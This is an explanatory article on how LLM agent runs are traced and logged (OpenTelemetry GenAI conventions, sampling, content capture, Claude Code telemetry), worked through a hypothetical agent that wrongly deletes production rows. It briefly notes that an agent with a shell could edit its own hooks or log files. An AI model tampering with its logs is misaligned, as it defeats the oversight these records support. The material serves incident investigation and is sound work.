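# Trace and telemetry schemas for recording language model agent runs

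## How an agent run is recorded

A language model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it call tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a database client. The software around the model can keep a structured record of each model call and tool call as the run proceeds. Engineers mostly use these records to find bugs and track cost. Investigators use them after an accident for the harder job of reconstructing what the agent did. How much they can reconstruct depends on the format of the record and on where the recording code runs.

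### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The program that runs the loop, called the harness, builds a prompt from instructions, tool definitions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. Because the model only produces text, it can act on files and databases only through the harness.

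The trajectory of a run is the full sequence of model inputs, model outputs, tool executions and results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, not in the final answer. A transcript is a stored copy of the messages, tool calls and results, in order. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish them, because a trajectory exists whether or not it is recorded. The guide does distinguish the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the world. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

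A hypothetical run shows how much the two can differ. A user asks an agent to remove inactive test accounts from staging, the copy of a system that a company uses for testing.

- Model call 1 requests a list of the databases. The result names app-db-1 (staging) and app-db-2 (production).
- Model call 2 sends a DELETE command to app-db-2, the wrong one. The database removes 4,812 rows, but its reply arrives too late and the call times out.
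- The harness repeats the call without going back to the model. The repeat succeeds with 0 rows, because the matching rows are already gone.
- Model call 3 receives the result of the repeat and reports that no matching accounts were found.

The closing report is an accurate summary of the last result that the model received, and it is badly wrong about what happened.

### Traces, spans and events

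Most agent tracing tools take their format from the tracing of ordinary web services. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, part of the documentation of a widely used open standard, defines the basic terms. A span is one timed operation with a name, a start, an end and an identifier. A trace is a tree of spans that share one trace identifier, and every span except the root carries the identifier of its parent. Attributes are named values attached to a span, such as the name of the model or the number of tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for). The staging run could produce this tree:

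```
agent run: remove inactive test accounts from staging
├── model call 1             requests list_databases
├── tool: list_databases     returns app-db-1, app-db-2
├── model call 2             requests run_sql on app-db-2
├── tool: run_sql
│   ├── DELETE               timeout         status: Error
│   └── DELETE (repeat)      0 rows          status: Unset
└── model call 3             reports no matching accounts
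```

OpenTelemetry allows three status values, and the default, Unset, means that the operation finished without an error. So the DELETE that destroyed 4,812 rows has the status Error, and the one that did nothing has the status Unset. Anyone who reads only the statuses will draw the same false conclusion as the model. This tree does at least show the timeout. A recorder that writes a single span per tool call, with only the final result, would omit it.

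An event is a timestamped log record that marks a single moment, such as a user clicking "approve". OpenTelemetry used to store events inside spans, but its *Deprecating Span Events API* now tells developers to write new ones as separate log records that carry the current span's identifiers. Existing views should keep working, but a team that exports its traces but not its logs could lose its record of approvals.

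Recording everything costs money, so many teams keep only a sample of traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* distinguishes head sampling from tail sampling. Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at the start, usually from the trace identifier and a fixed percentage, before anyone knows how the run will turn out. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the spans are in and then applies rules such as "keep every trace that contains an error". For a busy service, 1% of traces or fewer can represent the rest very accurately, but an investigator needs one particular run. At a 1% head-sampling rate, there is a 99% chance that the staging run's trace is not kept. The tail-sampling rule would keep it, but only because of the timeout. If the DELETE on production had worked at once, the trace would contain no error and the rule would not select it. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling for systems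 that produce only tens of small traces per second or fewer, and a team whose agents start a few runs a minute is well below that.

Trace context lets several programs add spans to the same trace. The calling program sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request, and the receiving program uses them to attach its spans to the same tree. *Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards consortium W3C, defines the format as one HTTP header containing a version number, a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte identifier for the caller's span, and a set of flags. The standard so far defines only one flag, which indicates whether the caller may have recorded the request.

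Without shared context, someone has to join the records afterwards. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Context also tends not to pass between organisations. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* warns that identifiers sent to outside services may reveal how a company's systems fit together, and that those received from outside may be forged. If app-db-2 belongs to a cloud provider, its log will probably share no identifier with the agent's trace, so an investigator will have to match the two by time and content.

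### Four places for a recorder

The code that records an agent run can run in the library that calls the model, in a proxy in front of the model, in the harness, or on the model provider's side.

Patching the client library takes the least work. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a tool that diagnoses failed runs. Its recorder wraps the known entry points of the model libraries, stores each full request and response, and removes the wrappers when the session ends, so the agent's own code stays unchanged. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) patches a lower level, the send function of httpx, a Python library for HTTP requests. This covers every framework that reaches its model through httpx, and no others. If a client library automatically retries a failed model request, a wrapper around the library's method records one call, whereas a patch on the HTTP function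 records each attempt.

A recorder in the model client records only the tool activity that appears in messages passing through the client. In the staging run, it would record the DELETE when the model requests it and the result "0 rows" when the harness sends it back, but not the timeout.

A proxy captures the same traffic from outside the agent's process, whatever language the harness is written in. Codex can be used with a proxy without changing its code because the address of the model endpoint is a setting. A proxy is also harder to bypass. Mishra and Sharad (2026) make this point about gateways between agents and their tools in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, but it also applies to model proxies. If network rules force all traffic through the gateway, the absence of a call from its log is evidence that the call did not take place, while a wrapper inside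 the agent's process offers only best-effort coverage.

The harness determines how much of the conversation a captured request contains. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, so the last request of a short run holds nearly everything that came before. The same interface lets a harness send a reference to the previous response instead, and a proxy would then need to capture every request in order to rebuild the conversation.

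The harness is the best single place to record a run for most purposes, because it executes the tools, retries failed calls and asks for approvals. Many harnesses offer hooks, which are functions or commands that run at fixed points in the agent's loop. *GENESIS* (2026), a system of agents for developing 6G radio networks, can run on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which exposed 29 hook events at the time. GENESIS subscribes to five of them and uses the one that fires after each tool call to log the call and its result. *SemaClaw* (2026), a harness for personal agents, also has a hook point for permission requests, so its logs can include approvals.

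The GENESIS paper calls hooks an objective witness because they run outside the model's control. This seems right only if the agent cannot edit the hook or its log file, and an agent with a shell on the same machine might be able to. Mishra and Sharad are more cautious about code that records a run from inside the agent's runtime, since someone may have misconfigured or tampered with it.

In the staging run, the harness could record both attempts, the timeout and its own decision to retry. It could not record the 4,812 rows because it never received that number. It also lacks access to part of the model's input and reasoning. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server, not Codex, decides the order of the first items in the prompt and supplies the system message, which has the highest priority of the instructions. The model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. When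 a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. After that, even a complete log on the user's machine does not contain, in readable form, everything the model received.

The model provider has the prompt as the model processed it, including the system message, and can decrypt the reasoning. It only has what passes through its own interface, so it receives a tool result as text from the harness and has no independent evidence that the tool ran. The provider may also have kept none of this data. For customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data, so recovering old reasoning would require both the customer's saved blocks and OpenAI's key.

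None of these recorders captures what happened inside app-db-2. The number 4,812 could only come from a target-side record, a log that the database itself keeps. For actions on the agent's own machine, *AgentSight* (2025) records from outside the application, using operating system probes that capture both the agent's model traffic and its processes' actions. The difficulty is separating the agent's activity from everything else on the machine and matching each low-level action to the request that led to it.

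*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 logging approaches from the research literature and finds that most embed the recorder in the agent's runtime or framework, where much of the context is available. A smaller group records from outside by intercepting traffic at a boundary, and only a few do both. The logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timing. They less often include reasoning and permissions, because a recorder cannot get these just by intercepting a call. Some component has to expose them and link them to the action.

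### What an investigator would ask

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have the inputs and outputs of every component, including the user's prompt, the system prompt and tool results. Applying this recommendation to the staging run, and extending it to the systems around the agent, raises seven questions.

1. What text did the model see? If the labels "staging" and "production" reached it intact, the model chose badly. If the harness cut them off to save space, the fault lies elsewhere.
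2. What exact arguments did the model send? The database name matters here, and so does the condition that selected the rows.
3. Did the failed attempt take effect? The agent's side has only a timeout, which is compatible with 4,812 deleted rows and with none.
4. Who issued the retry? It could have been the model, the harness or the database client, and each would need a different fix.
5. Which credential did the call use, and why did a staging task have write access to production?
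6. Did anyone approve the DELETE, and did the approval screen show the name of the database?
7. Which versions of the model, the prompt and the tools were running? Codex ships model-specific instructions with the program, so an update can change the prompt. External tool servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation.

Determining on whose behalf an agent acted is harder than identifying the credential it used. Mishra and Sharad show that ordinary traces and audit logs cannot, in general, establish whom the agent was acting for. Suppose two people give tasks to the same agent at the same time, and the records contain six actions in two traces, across a file store, a chat service and a wiki. These records are consistent with each trace belonging to a different person, but also with all the file-store actions belonging to one person and the rest to the other.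 The proof is short because it assumes that the records omit whose authority applied, and the conclusion follows almost directly. Still, the result means that one trace cannot be assumed to be one person's task. Retries and sub-agents can spread a single task over several traces, and adding a session number does not help if each retry opens a new session.

Everyday uses of traces require far less information. To track cost, a team needs the model name, the token counts and a label for the task. AgentOpt records little more than that, adding the response time and whether the answer came from a cache. In the five-agent system for IT operations, traces show which agent is slow and which step led to a wrong answer.

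Debugging does need content, often from well before the point of failure. When Zhao and colleagues examined 83 failed runs on a benchmark of banking tasks, they traced 78 to a wrong or missing tool action. In 62 of those, the first mistake came before the final failure, by as many as 26 required steps. But the benchmark supplied the correct actions for comparison, and nobody had to find out whose credential an agent had used or whether a person had approved the call. A developer can also make up for a thin record by running the task again. Anthropic says teams without systematic tests usually wait for complaints, reproduce the problem by hand and fix it. Huo and colleagues point out that reproducing a problem is unreliable with agents, since the same input can lead to different tool calls on different runs. A developer can repeat the staging task until the error comes back, but an investigator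 can't use a rerun that picks app-db-1 to establish what happened in the run that picked app-db-2.

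## The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's trace format does not fix the names of attributes, so two programs can produce valid traces that describe the same model call in incompatible ways. One library might store the model's name as `model` and another as `llm.name`. Semantic conventions solve this problem by defining shared names and meanings. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents, tools and document search, and most of their attribute names start with `gen_ai`. They are the closest thing agent developers have to a common record format. Most importantly for an investigator, a library that follows the conventions leaves out the prompts, replies, tool arguments and results by default, though it records which model and tools ran, how long they took and how many tokens they used.

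### Requirement levels

Every attribute has a requirement level. A library must always record a required attribute. It must record a conditionally required attribute when a stated condition holds, such as the call failing. It should record a recommended attribute by default if the value is easy to obtain, and an opt-in attribute only if the user asks for it.

Very little is always required. In the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call needs only the name of the operation and the name of the provider. Even the name of the requested model comes with the condition "if available". These are the main attributes:

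| Attribute | Span | Requirement level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | All `gen_ai` spans | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Inference, embeddings, create agent, invoke agent | Required |
| `error.type` | All `gen_ai` spans | Conditionally required, if the operation failed |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Inference, agent spans | Conditionally required, if available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Inference, invoke agent | Conditionally required, when available |
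| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `.name`, `.version` | Agent spans | Conditionally required, if applicable or available |
| `gen_ai.workflow.name` | Workflow | Conditionally required, when available |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Retrieval, invoke agent | Conditionally required, when applicable |
| `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.response.id` | Inference | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Inference | Recommended |
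| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `.output_tokens` | Inference | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Execute tool | Recommended (the identifier if available) |
| `mcp.method.name` | Model Context Protocol calls | Required |
| `mcp.session.id`, `mcp.protocol.version` | Model Context Protocol calls | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Inference, invoke agent, workflow | Opt-in |
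| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Inference, agent spans | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Inference, invoke agent | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Execute tool | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Execute tool | Opt-in, and only for a successful execution |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Retrieval | Opt-in |

### The spans

An inference span represents one request to a model and the response. Its name combines the operation and the model, as in `chat gpt-4`. It can record token counts, settings such as the temperature, and the reason the model stopped generating. The stop reason is worth checking after an incident because it can show that the output hit a length limit and may be incomplete.

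*Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) explains that the span should cover the whole operation, including the client library's automatic retries. If the span starts after a rejected request, a successful retry looks like one fast call. Including the retries gets the timing right but merges several attempts into one span.

Under the defaults, token counts are the only evidence of how much text the model received. An unexpectedly low count might mean that the harness cut off a tool result, but it might also mean that the count omits cached tokens (input that the provider has stored from earlier requests). The conventions include cached tokens in the input total. Holloran notes that Anthropic's input count excludes them, unlike OpenAI's. A library that copies Anthropic's number into the trace will make a long, heavily cached prompt look short.

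Searching documents produces embedding spans and retrieval spans. An embedding call turns text into a vector for search, and its span has no attribute for the text. A retrieval span covers the search itself. The query and the list of documents are opt-in, and each document entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. If someone edits a document after the run, an entry with only those two fields will still identify it but won't show what the agent read.

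OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans specifically for agents. A create-agent span usually applies to remote services, where an application first sets up an agent and later calls it. An invoke-agent span covers a run, with model calls and tool calls nested beneath it. Both can include the agent's name, identifier and version. Version 1.40 of the conventions, which *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Anhaia, 2026) dates to February 2026, added the version attribute. The developer chooses the attribute's string value, so it identifies the prompt and the tools only if someone updates it whenever either changes.

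A later version of the page splits the invoke-agent span in two, one for remote services and one for agents inside the application. The remote span no longer lists the responding model or the response identifier, which is reasonable because one run can involve many model calls. But those calls happen on someone else's server, so the application may have no spans for them. In that case, only the service's records could show which models responded.

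The later version also adds a workflow span for a process that coordinates several agents. Libraries should emit it only where they can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI should emit it because the framework has a separate concept of a "crew" of agents, but Google's Agent Development Kit should not, because its coordinator is itself an agent. Two systems that do the same work can therefore produce span trees of different shapes, and an investigator can't count agents just by counting invoke-agent spans.

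The execute-tool span, which covers the harness running a tool, is the key record for most incidents. It requires only the operation name. The tool's name, type, description and call identifier are recommended but its arguments are not, so a typical record shows that the agent ran `run_sql` but not the SQL. The call identifier matches the one in the model's tool call, so an investigator can pair each call with its execution.

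The attribute for a tool's result applies only to successful executions. A failed execution gets an error class such as `timeout`, which is meant to be a short code, not a full message. A shell command might delete half a directory and then stop with a permission error. Its output would list the deleted files, but the result attribute would not record it. If the harness passes the output to the model, it will appear in the input messages of the next model call, provided that recording of those messages is turned on. If the harness handles the failure itself, as in the staging run, the output won't appear there either.

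Tools often run in application code that no tracing library covers, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add execute-tool spans there by hand. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that no tool ran. Adding automatic tracing for a new agent framework is slow, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). Engineers have to find places in the framework to attach the recorder, map the framework's operations to the conventions, test the output and keep up with changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

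Agents reach many tools on separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenTelemetry has attributes for the method, the protocol version, the session and the address of a requested resource, such as `postgres://database/customers/schema`. Koog's *Mcp*, a reference page for an agent framework, lists the method as required and the version and session as recommended. If an execute-tool span already exists for a call, the MCP library should add its attributes to that span so that one call doesn't look like two.

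The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project also adopted a convention for passing trace context, which puts the trace identifiers in the `_meta` field of the request. The usual HTTP header is not enough because some MCP servers are local processes that exchange messages with the agent through standard input and output. A server that reads the identifiers can attach its spans to the agent's trace. A database that the server calls stays outside the trace unless the server passes the context on.

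### Which model answered

The conventions have separate attributes for the model an application requests and the model that responds. OpenTelemetry's example values are `gpt-4` for the request and `gpt-4-0613` for the response. Vendors often accept a general name and route it to a dated version, so after an incident the response value is better evidence of which model ran. However, the conventions only recommend recording it, so it may be missing.

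Both model names must be the vendor's exact name for the model, but they don't have to identify an exact build, because the vendor decides what a name covers. A vendor could change the serving software, the numerical precision or a hidden system message without changing the name, and traces from before and after the change would look identical. A fine-tuned model's name should be more specific than the base model's, but it doesn't have to include a hash of the weights. An application can record the random seed it sent, but according to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely.

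The provider name is even less reliable. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format through OpenAI's client library. The tracing library sets the provider name from the information available to it, so a trace may contain `openai` when another company's model produced the response. The server address can help identify the actual provider. Provider-specific pages, such as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, extend the general conventions and can add detail.

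### Recording the text

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle instructions, inputs and outputs. The default is to record none of them. An application can instead record them as attributes on its spans, which suits test environments and other cases where the volume is manageable and privacy doesn't prevent it. For production systems that handle large volumes of data or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and recording references to it on the spans.

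The stated reasons for the default are that the text is sensitive and often large. Storing it can be expensive, regulations may restrict it, and the people who need performance data may not be the people who should read users' messages. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than its database. Copying a customer's record from the database into a prompt, and then into a trace, would then expose it to people who can't query the database.

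Leaving content capture off by default makes sense for a general-purpose library, whose developers can't know whether prompts will contain sensitive data such as medical records. It is a poor fit for a team whose agent can write to a production database, because the team can't capture a run's content after the run has ended. LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix and the OpenAI Agents SDK capture content by default.

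The reasons also apply to some content much more than others. A prompt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, much of it customer data. The arguments of a DELETE command usually fit on one line and are among the most valuable things an investigator could have. According to Holloran, one setting governs both. Its values (`NO_CONTENT`, `SPAN_ONLY`, `EVENT_ONLY` and `SPAN_AND_EVENT`) determine where content goes but can't select which content to keep, so a team that wants tool arguments without prompts has to write its own filter.

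Turning capture on can also fail silently. Holloran calls the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, while OpenTelemetry's documentation for its Python utilities uses `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. A library that reads one name will ignore the other. In Python, the four values also apply only after the user has opted in to the latest version of the conventions through a different setting. In *GenAI instrumentation not capturing content message*, the user julianocosta89 reported using both settings while working on OpenTelemetry's demonstration application, and the spans switched to the new format but still contained no messages. It would be sensible to check that the text appears in a test trace before relying on it.

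Captured text may still be incomplete. Libraries may let users filter or shorten messages, and the April 2026 span definitions include no attribute to mark that this has happened. Because of the size of tool definitions, the April text advises against recording them by default, and the later version advises against recording their optional parts by default. An execute-tool span carries the description of the tool that ran. But a misleading description can also affect an agent that never calls the tool, and that description would be missing.

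### How far external storage helps

External storage works well for limiting access, since engineers can use the spans to study slow calls while a much smaller group has permission to open the text. It only partly solves the problem of sensitive data, because the company still holds the text and has to secure it, delete it on time and respond to legal requests for it.

It also avoids the size limits that many tracing systems place on attributes, but it does not reduce the total volume stored, which grows quickly in agent runs. If each of 100 model calls adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation and the harness resends the whole conversation every time, the last request contains 200,000 tokens. The 100 stored requests total 10.1 million tokens, or about 40 megabytes at four characters per token. Storing each message once would reduce this by a factor of about 50, but OpenTelemetry's description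 of the pattern does not cover how to do so.

Applications upload content through a hook, a function that they supply and that the tracing library calls with the instructions, inputs, outputs and span. Support for the hook is optional. NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0* lists it as an addition in a September 2025 release of OpenTelemetry's Python utilities, and OpenTelemetry's current package includes a version of the hook that can write to many kinds of storage.

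The hook is useful to investigators for two reasons. It should work independently of the settings that put content on spans, so a company can save all the content while keeping it out of its traces. The library should also call the hook whether or not sampling keeps the trace, so a team could keep only 1% of its traces and still save every prompt. OpenTelemetry also allows content to be uploaded later, in the pipeline that processes finished spans. That method depends on the spans' content attributes, so it can't save the text from a trace that head sampling has already dropped.

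The hook is supposed to record a reference to the stored text on the span. If sampling drops the trace, that reference is lost and nothing points to the text in storage. A developer can avoid this by saving the trace identifier, the time and the agent's name with the text. The conventions do not yet standardise any of this, and the April text has a TODO where it should explain how to record references to external content. A general-purpose viewer therefore has no standard way to find the text, and each company needs its own code to match the text to its trace.

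The hook may also change the messages, for example to remove names, and a library that also records content on spans should use the changed version. Both copies can then differ from what the model received. The hook receives the messages of model calls, not the separate records of tool execution, so like any recorder in the model client, it would not record the timeout in the staging run.

The April text's section on streaming is another TODO. Many applications receive a response in small pieces as the model generates it. If the connection breaks halfway, an investigator would want to know which pieces arrived and whether the harness acted on them. By December the conventions had attributes for whether a request used streaming and for the time to the first piece, which help measure speed but don't record either of those things.

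### Sampling and rare events

Head sampling can use only the information available when a span starts. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, libraries should supply the operation, provider, requested model and server address at the start of a model call, but only the operation name at the start of a tool execution. None of these distinguishes a routine call from a disastrous one. A sampler can also read the span's name, which includes the tool's name, but the sampling decision for the whole tree is usually made at the root span, before the agent has chosen any tools.

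Random sampling often misses rare faults. If a team keeps each trace with probability *p* and a fault occurs in *m* runs, the chance of keeping at least one example is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, the chance is just under 10% for ten faulty runs. It takes 69 faulty runs to reach 50% and 299 to reach 95%, so sampling at this rate works only for bugs that affect hundreds of runs. It can also give false reassurance, because if three runs out of 10,000 went badly wrong, there is a 97% chance that the sample contains none of them.

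Incidents that span several traces are even harder to capture in full, because each trace can be sampled independently. At a 10% sampling rate, the chance of keeping all of three independently sampled traces is 0.1%.

Tail sampling can use everything in the finished spans, but by default these omit tool arguments. A rule such as "keep every trace that touches app-db-2" cannot match any trace unless another library recorded the database name. A rule based on tool names would work, since spans normally include them. For most teams that need to sample, the best easy improvement would probably be to keep every trace that includes a call to a tool that can write or delete data.

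### The staging run under the conventions

With the default settings and no sampling, the staging run could look like this:

```
invoke_agent cleanup-agent
├── chat model-x                   1,840 tokens in, 31 out
├── execute_tool list_databases    call_01
├── chat model-x                   1,905 tokens in, 58 out
├── execute_tool run_sql           call_02    error.type: timeout
├── execute_tool run_sql           call_02
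└── chat model-x                   1,990 tokens in, 24 out
```

This assumes the harness writes one span per attempt. The April text does not specify how to record retried tool calls.

In this trace, both attempts have the identifier `call_02` and no model call separates them, so the harness repeated the command on its own. But nothing in the trace indicates that the command was a DELETE or that it went to production.

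With content capture on, the tool spans gain their arguments, and the second one gains a result:

```
execute_tool run_sql    call_02    error.type: timeout
    arguments   {"database": "app-db-2",
                 "query": "DELETE FROM accounts
                           WHERE last_login < '2026-01-01'"}

execute_tool run_sql    call_02
    arguments   (the same)
    result      {"rows_affected": 0}
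```

The cause is now much clearer. In staging, where every account is a test account, a condition on the last login would be harmless. In production it selects real customers. The messages would also show whether the labels "staging" and "production" reached the model. The seven questions from the original example come out as follows:

| Question | Default | Content capture on |
| --- | --- | --- |
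| What text did the model see? | No, only its length in tokens | Mostly, apart from text that the provider added or a filter removed |
| What exact arguments did it send? | No | Yes |
| Did the failed attempt take effect? | No | No |
| Who issued the retry? | Yes, if each attempt has a span with the call identifier | The same |
| Which credential did the call use? | No | No, unless it happens to appear in the arguments |
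| Did anyone approve the DELETE? | No | No, unless the approval appears in the messages |
| Which versions were running? | Partly: model names, and the agent's version if the developer supplied one | Better, with the system instructions and any recorded tool definitions |

Content capture helps a lot with the first two questions and somewhat with the last. It can't show what happened in the failed attempt, because the outcome never reached the harness. The span definitions also have no standard attributes for the credential or the approval. TinyFish, a company that publishes a magazine on agents, argues that this is because the conventions are intended for developers. In its view, a developer can find out which build of an agent ran, but an auditor also needs to know who authorised it and under what limits. That seems right. A team can add its own attributes for these facts, and probably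 should, but other tools won't be able to interpret them.

If the harness's database client has its own OpenTelemetry recorder, it may supplement the default trace with spans that name the database and perhaps include the query. The gap in the agent's record would then matter less, but this depends on the particular tool rather than on the conventions for generative AI.

### History and status

OpenTelemetry set up a working group on generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime (2026), the group first worked on tracing calls to language models and later expanded to agents, MCP, content capture and the evaluation of answers.

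The rule on capturing content became stricter. In version 1.27, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed libraries to capture prompts and required only that users could turn this off. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* later permitted capture only if the application had enabled it. Both gave privacy as a reason.

Version 1.37 of the conventions, released in 2025, changed how libraries store messages. Before that, each message was a separate event, such as `gen_ai.system.message` for the system instructions. Anyone who wanted the full prompt had to collect the events and put them in order. Since 1.37, one structured attribute holds the whole chat history in the order the model received it, either on the span or on an event. Libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format until the user opts in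 to the new one, so recent software can still write old-style records.

The conventions moved to their own repository in 2026. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 5 May. The repository had 123 open issues later that month. OpenTelemetry has replaced the old documentation with a page titled *Moved*, which links to the new repository.

OpenTelemetry's own pages from April and June show no stable version of the conventions, but secondary sources disagree about whether one exists. In the April text, every `gen_ai` attribute has the status Development, and the only stable attributes on an inference span are the error type, server address and server port, which come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. In June, the front page of the project's new repository listed no releases. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model traffic, still found no official release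 on 21 August, and Holloran reported on 4 December that everything in the repository remained in Development. However, OpenObserve, an observability vendor, describes the core chat attributes as "Stable / Release Candidate" and safe for permanent dashboards, and Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reports that the working group stabilised the conventions in June 2026. Shah also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although the April text uses `gen_ai.provider.name`.

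This status matters in practice because names keep changing. The count of tokens written to a provider's cache was `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens` in April, but Holloran gives it as `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens` in December. A search for one name will miss records that use the other. OpenTelemetry normally handles this with a schema URL, an address attached to the data that identifies the version of the conventions in use. In June, the new repository listed its schema URL as a TODO. Without that address, an investigator with an old trace may have to infer the version from the attribute names. For example, a span with `gen_ai.system` probably comes from a library using version 1.36 or earlier, whatever the date of the run.

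## Claude Code's telemetry and its default settings

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an OpenTelemetry recorder built into its harness. The recorder can log the exact command an agent ran, what allowed it and the resulting commit. By default, it exports nothing to the organisation that uses the agent. Turning on export sends timings, sizes and outcomes, but prompts, arguments and results each need a further setting, and some content can't be exported under any settings.

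Claude Code's telemetry also covers agents that developers build with Anthropic's Agent SDK. According to Anthropic, the SDK runs Claude Code as a child process and produces no telemetry of its own. The child process sends its data directly to a collector, a server that the organisation sets up to receive OpenTelemetry data.

### The span tree

Claude Code can export metrics, events and traces, and each has its own switch. Metrics are running totals of things like tokens and cost, so they are of little use for reconstructing a single run. Traces give the most detail. Anthropic's *Monitoring* draws the tree roughly like this:

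```
claude_code.interaction                  one user prompt and the work it starts
├── claude_code.llm_request              one request to the model
└── claude_code.tool                     one tool call
    ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user     waiting for permission
    ├── claude_code.tool.execution           running the tool
    └── (subagent's llm_request and tool spans)
```

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to handle part of a task. Its spans are nested under the tool call that started it and include its identifier and its parent agent's, so the tree shows which agent delegated which work.

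Claude Code records the wait for permission and the execution as separate spans. If a user takes ten minutes to approve a command that runs for two seconds, the trace shows both durations. A very short wait, such as 300 milliseconds for a long shell command, probably means the user approved the command without reading it.

The model request span covers all of its retries. It records the total number of attempts and an event for each one, so several attempts don't look like a single slow call. The separate event log records only one error event, after Claude Code gives up, and omits the earlier failures.

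Spans for model requests and tool executions can have the status Error, but the parent `claude_code.tool` span of a failed execution always ends with the status Unset. A search for `claude_code.tool` spans with the status Error therefore returns nothing, even when tools have failed.

The spans only partly follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. A tool call's span is named `claude_code.tool` rather than `execute_tool`, although it carries the standard `gen_ai.tool.call.id`. The September 2026 span definitions still include `gen_ai.system`, the old name for the provider attribute, so a trace that uses it is not necessarily old. The definitions have no attribute for the model that responded, and `gen_ai.request.model` repeats the general `model` value. The input token count excludes cached tokens, so calculating the full length of a prompt requires adding three numbers.

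### The main events

Events are flat records rather than a tree, and they don't depend on tracing. Most of the security-relevant information is in them. Anthropic documents more than twenty types, of which these are the most useful after an accident:

| Event | When Claude Code writes it | What it contains by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `user_prompt` | On each prompt, including turns that Claude Code starts itself | Length of the prompt |
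| `api_request` | After a model request | Model, tokens, cost, duration, request identifier |
| `assistant_response` | After a response that includes text | Length of the text |
| `tool_decision` | When something allows or refuses a tool call | The decision, its source and the permission mode |
| `tool_result` | When a tool finishes | Success or failure, duration, sizes of input and result |
| `permission_mode_changed` | When the session becomes more or less permissive | Old and new mode, and usually the trigger |
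| `mcp_server_connection` | When a tool server connects, disconnects or fails | Status and type of connection |
| `compaction` | After Claude Code summarises a long conversation | Token counts before and after |
| `subagent_completed` | When a subagent returns its result | Type, number of tool calls, models used |

Each event includes a session identifier and, once the user has submitted a prompt, an identifier for that prompt. Filtering by prompt identifier returns every event that the prompt triggered. A refused tool call produces a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`, so a team that keeps only `tool_result` events has no record of refused calls.

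Suppose that Claude Code had carried out the staging run, reaching the databases through a Model Context Protocol server that the user had configured. With events on and everything else at its default, the log could look like this:

```
user_prompt         prompt_length: 42
api_request         model: model-x       output_tokens: 31
tool_decision       mcp_tool   accept    source: config
tool_result         mcp_tool   success: true
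api_request         model: model-x       output_tokens: 58
tool_decision       mcp_tool   accept    source: user_temporary
tool_result         mcp_tool   success: true    result size: 20 bytes
api_request         model: model-x       output_tokens: 24
assistant_response  response: <REDACTED>
```

This log records that a person approved the second call, but not what they approved, because Claude Code replaces the names of tools on user-configured servers with `mcp_tool`. Listing the databases and deleting from one of them therefore look the same. OpenTelemetry's default would at least include the name `run_sql`. Claude Code's tool spans include the tool name without an extra setting, so a team that also exports traces can tell the two calls apart.

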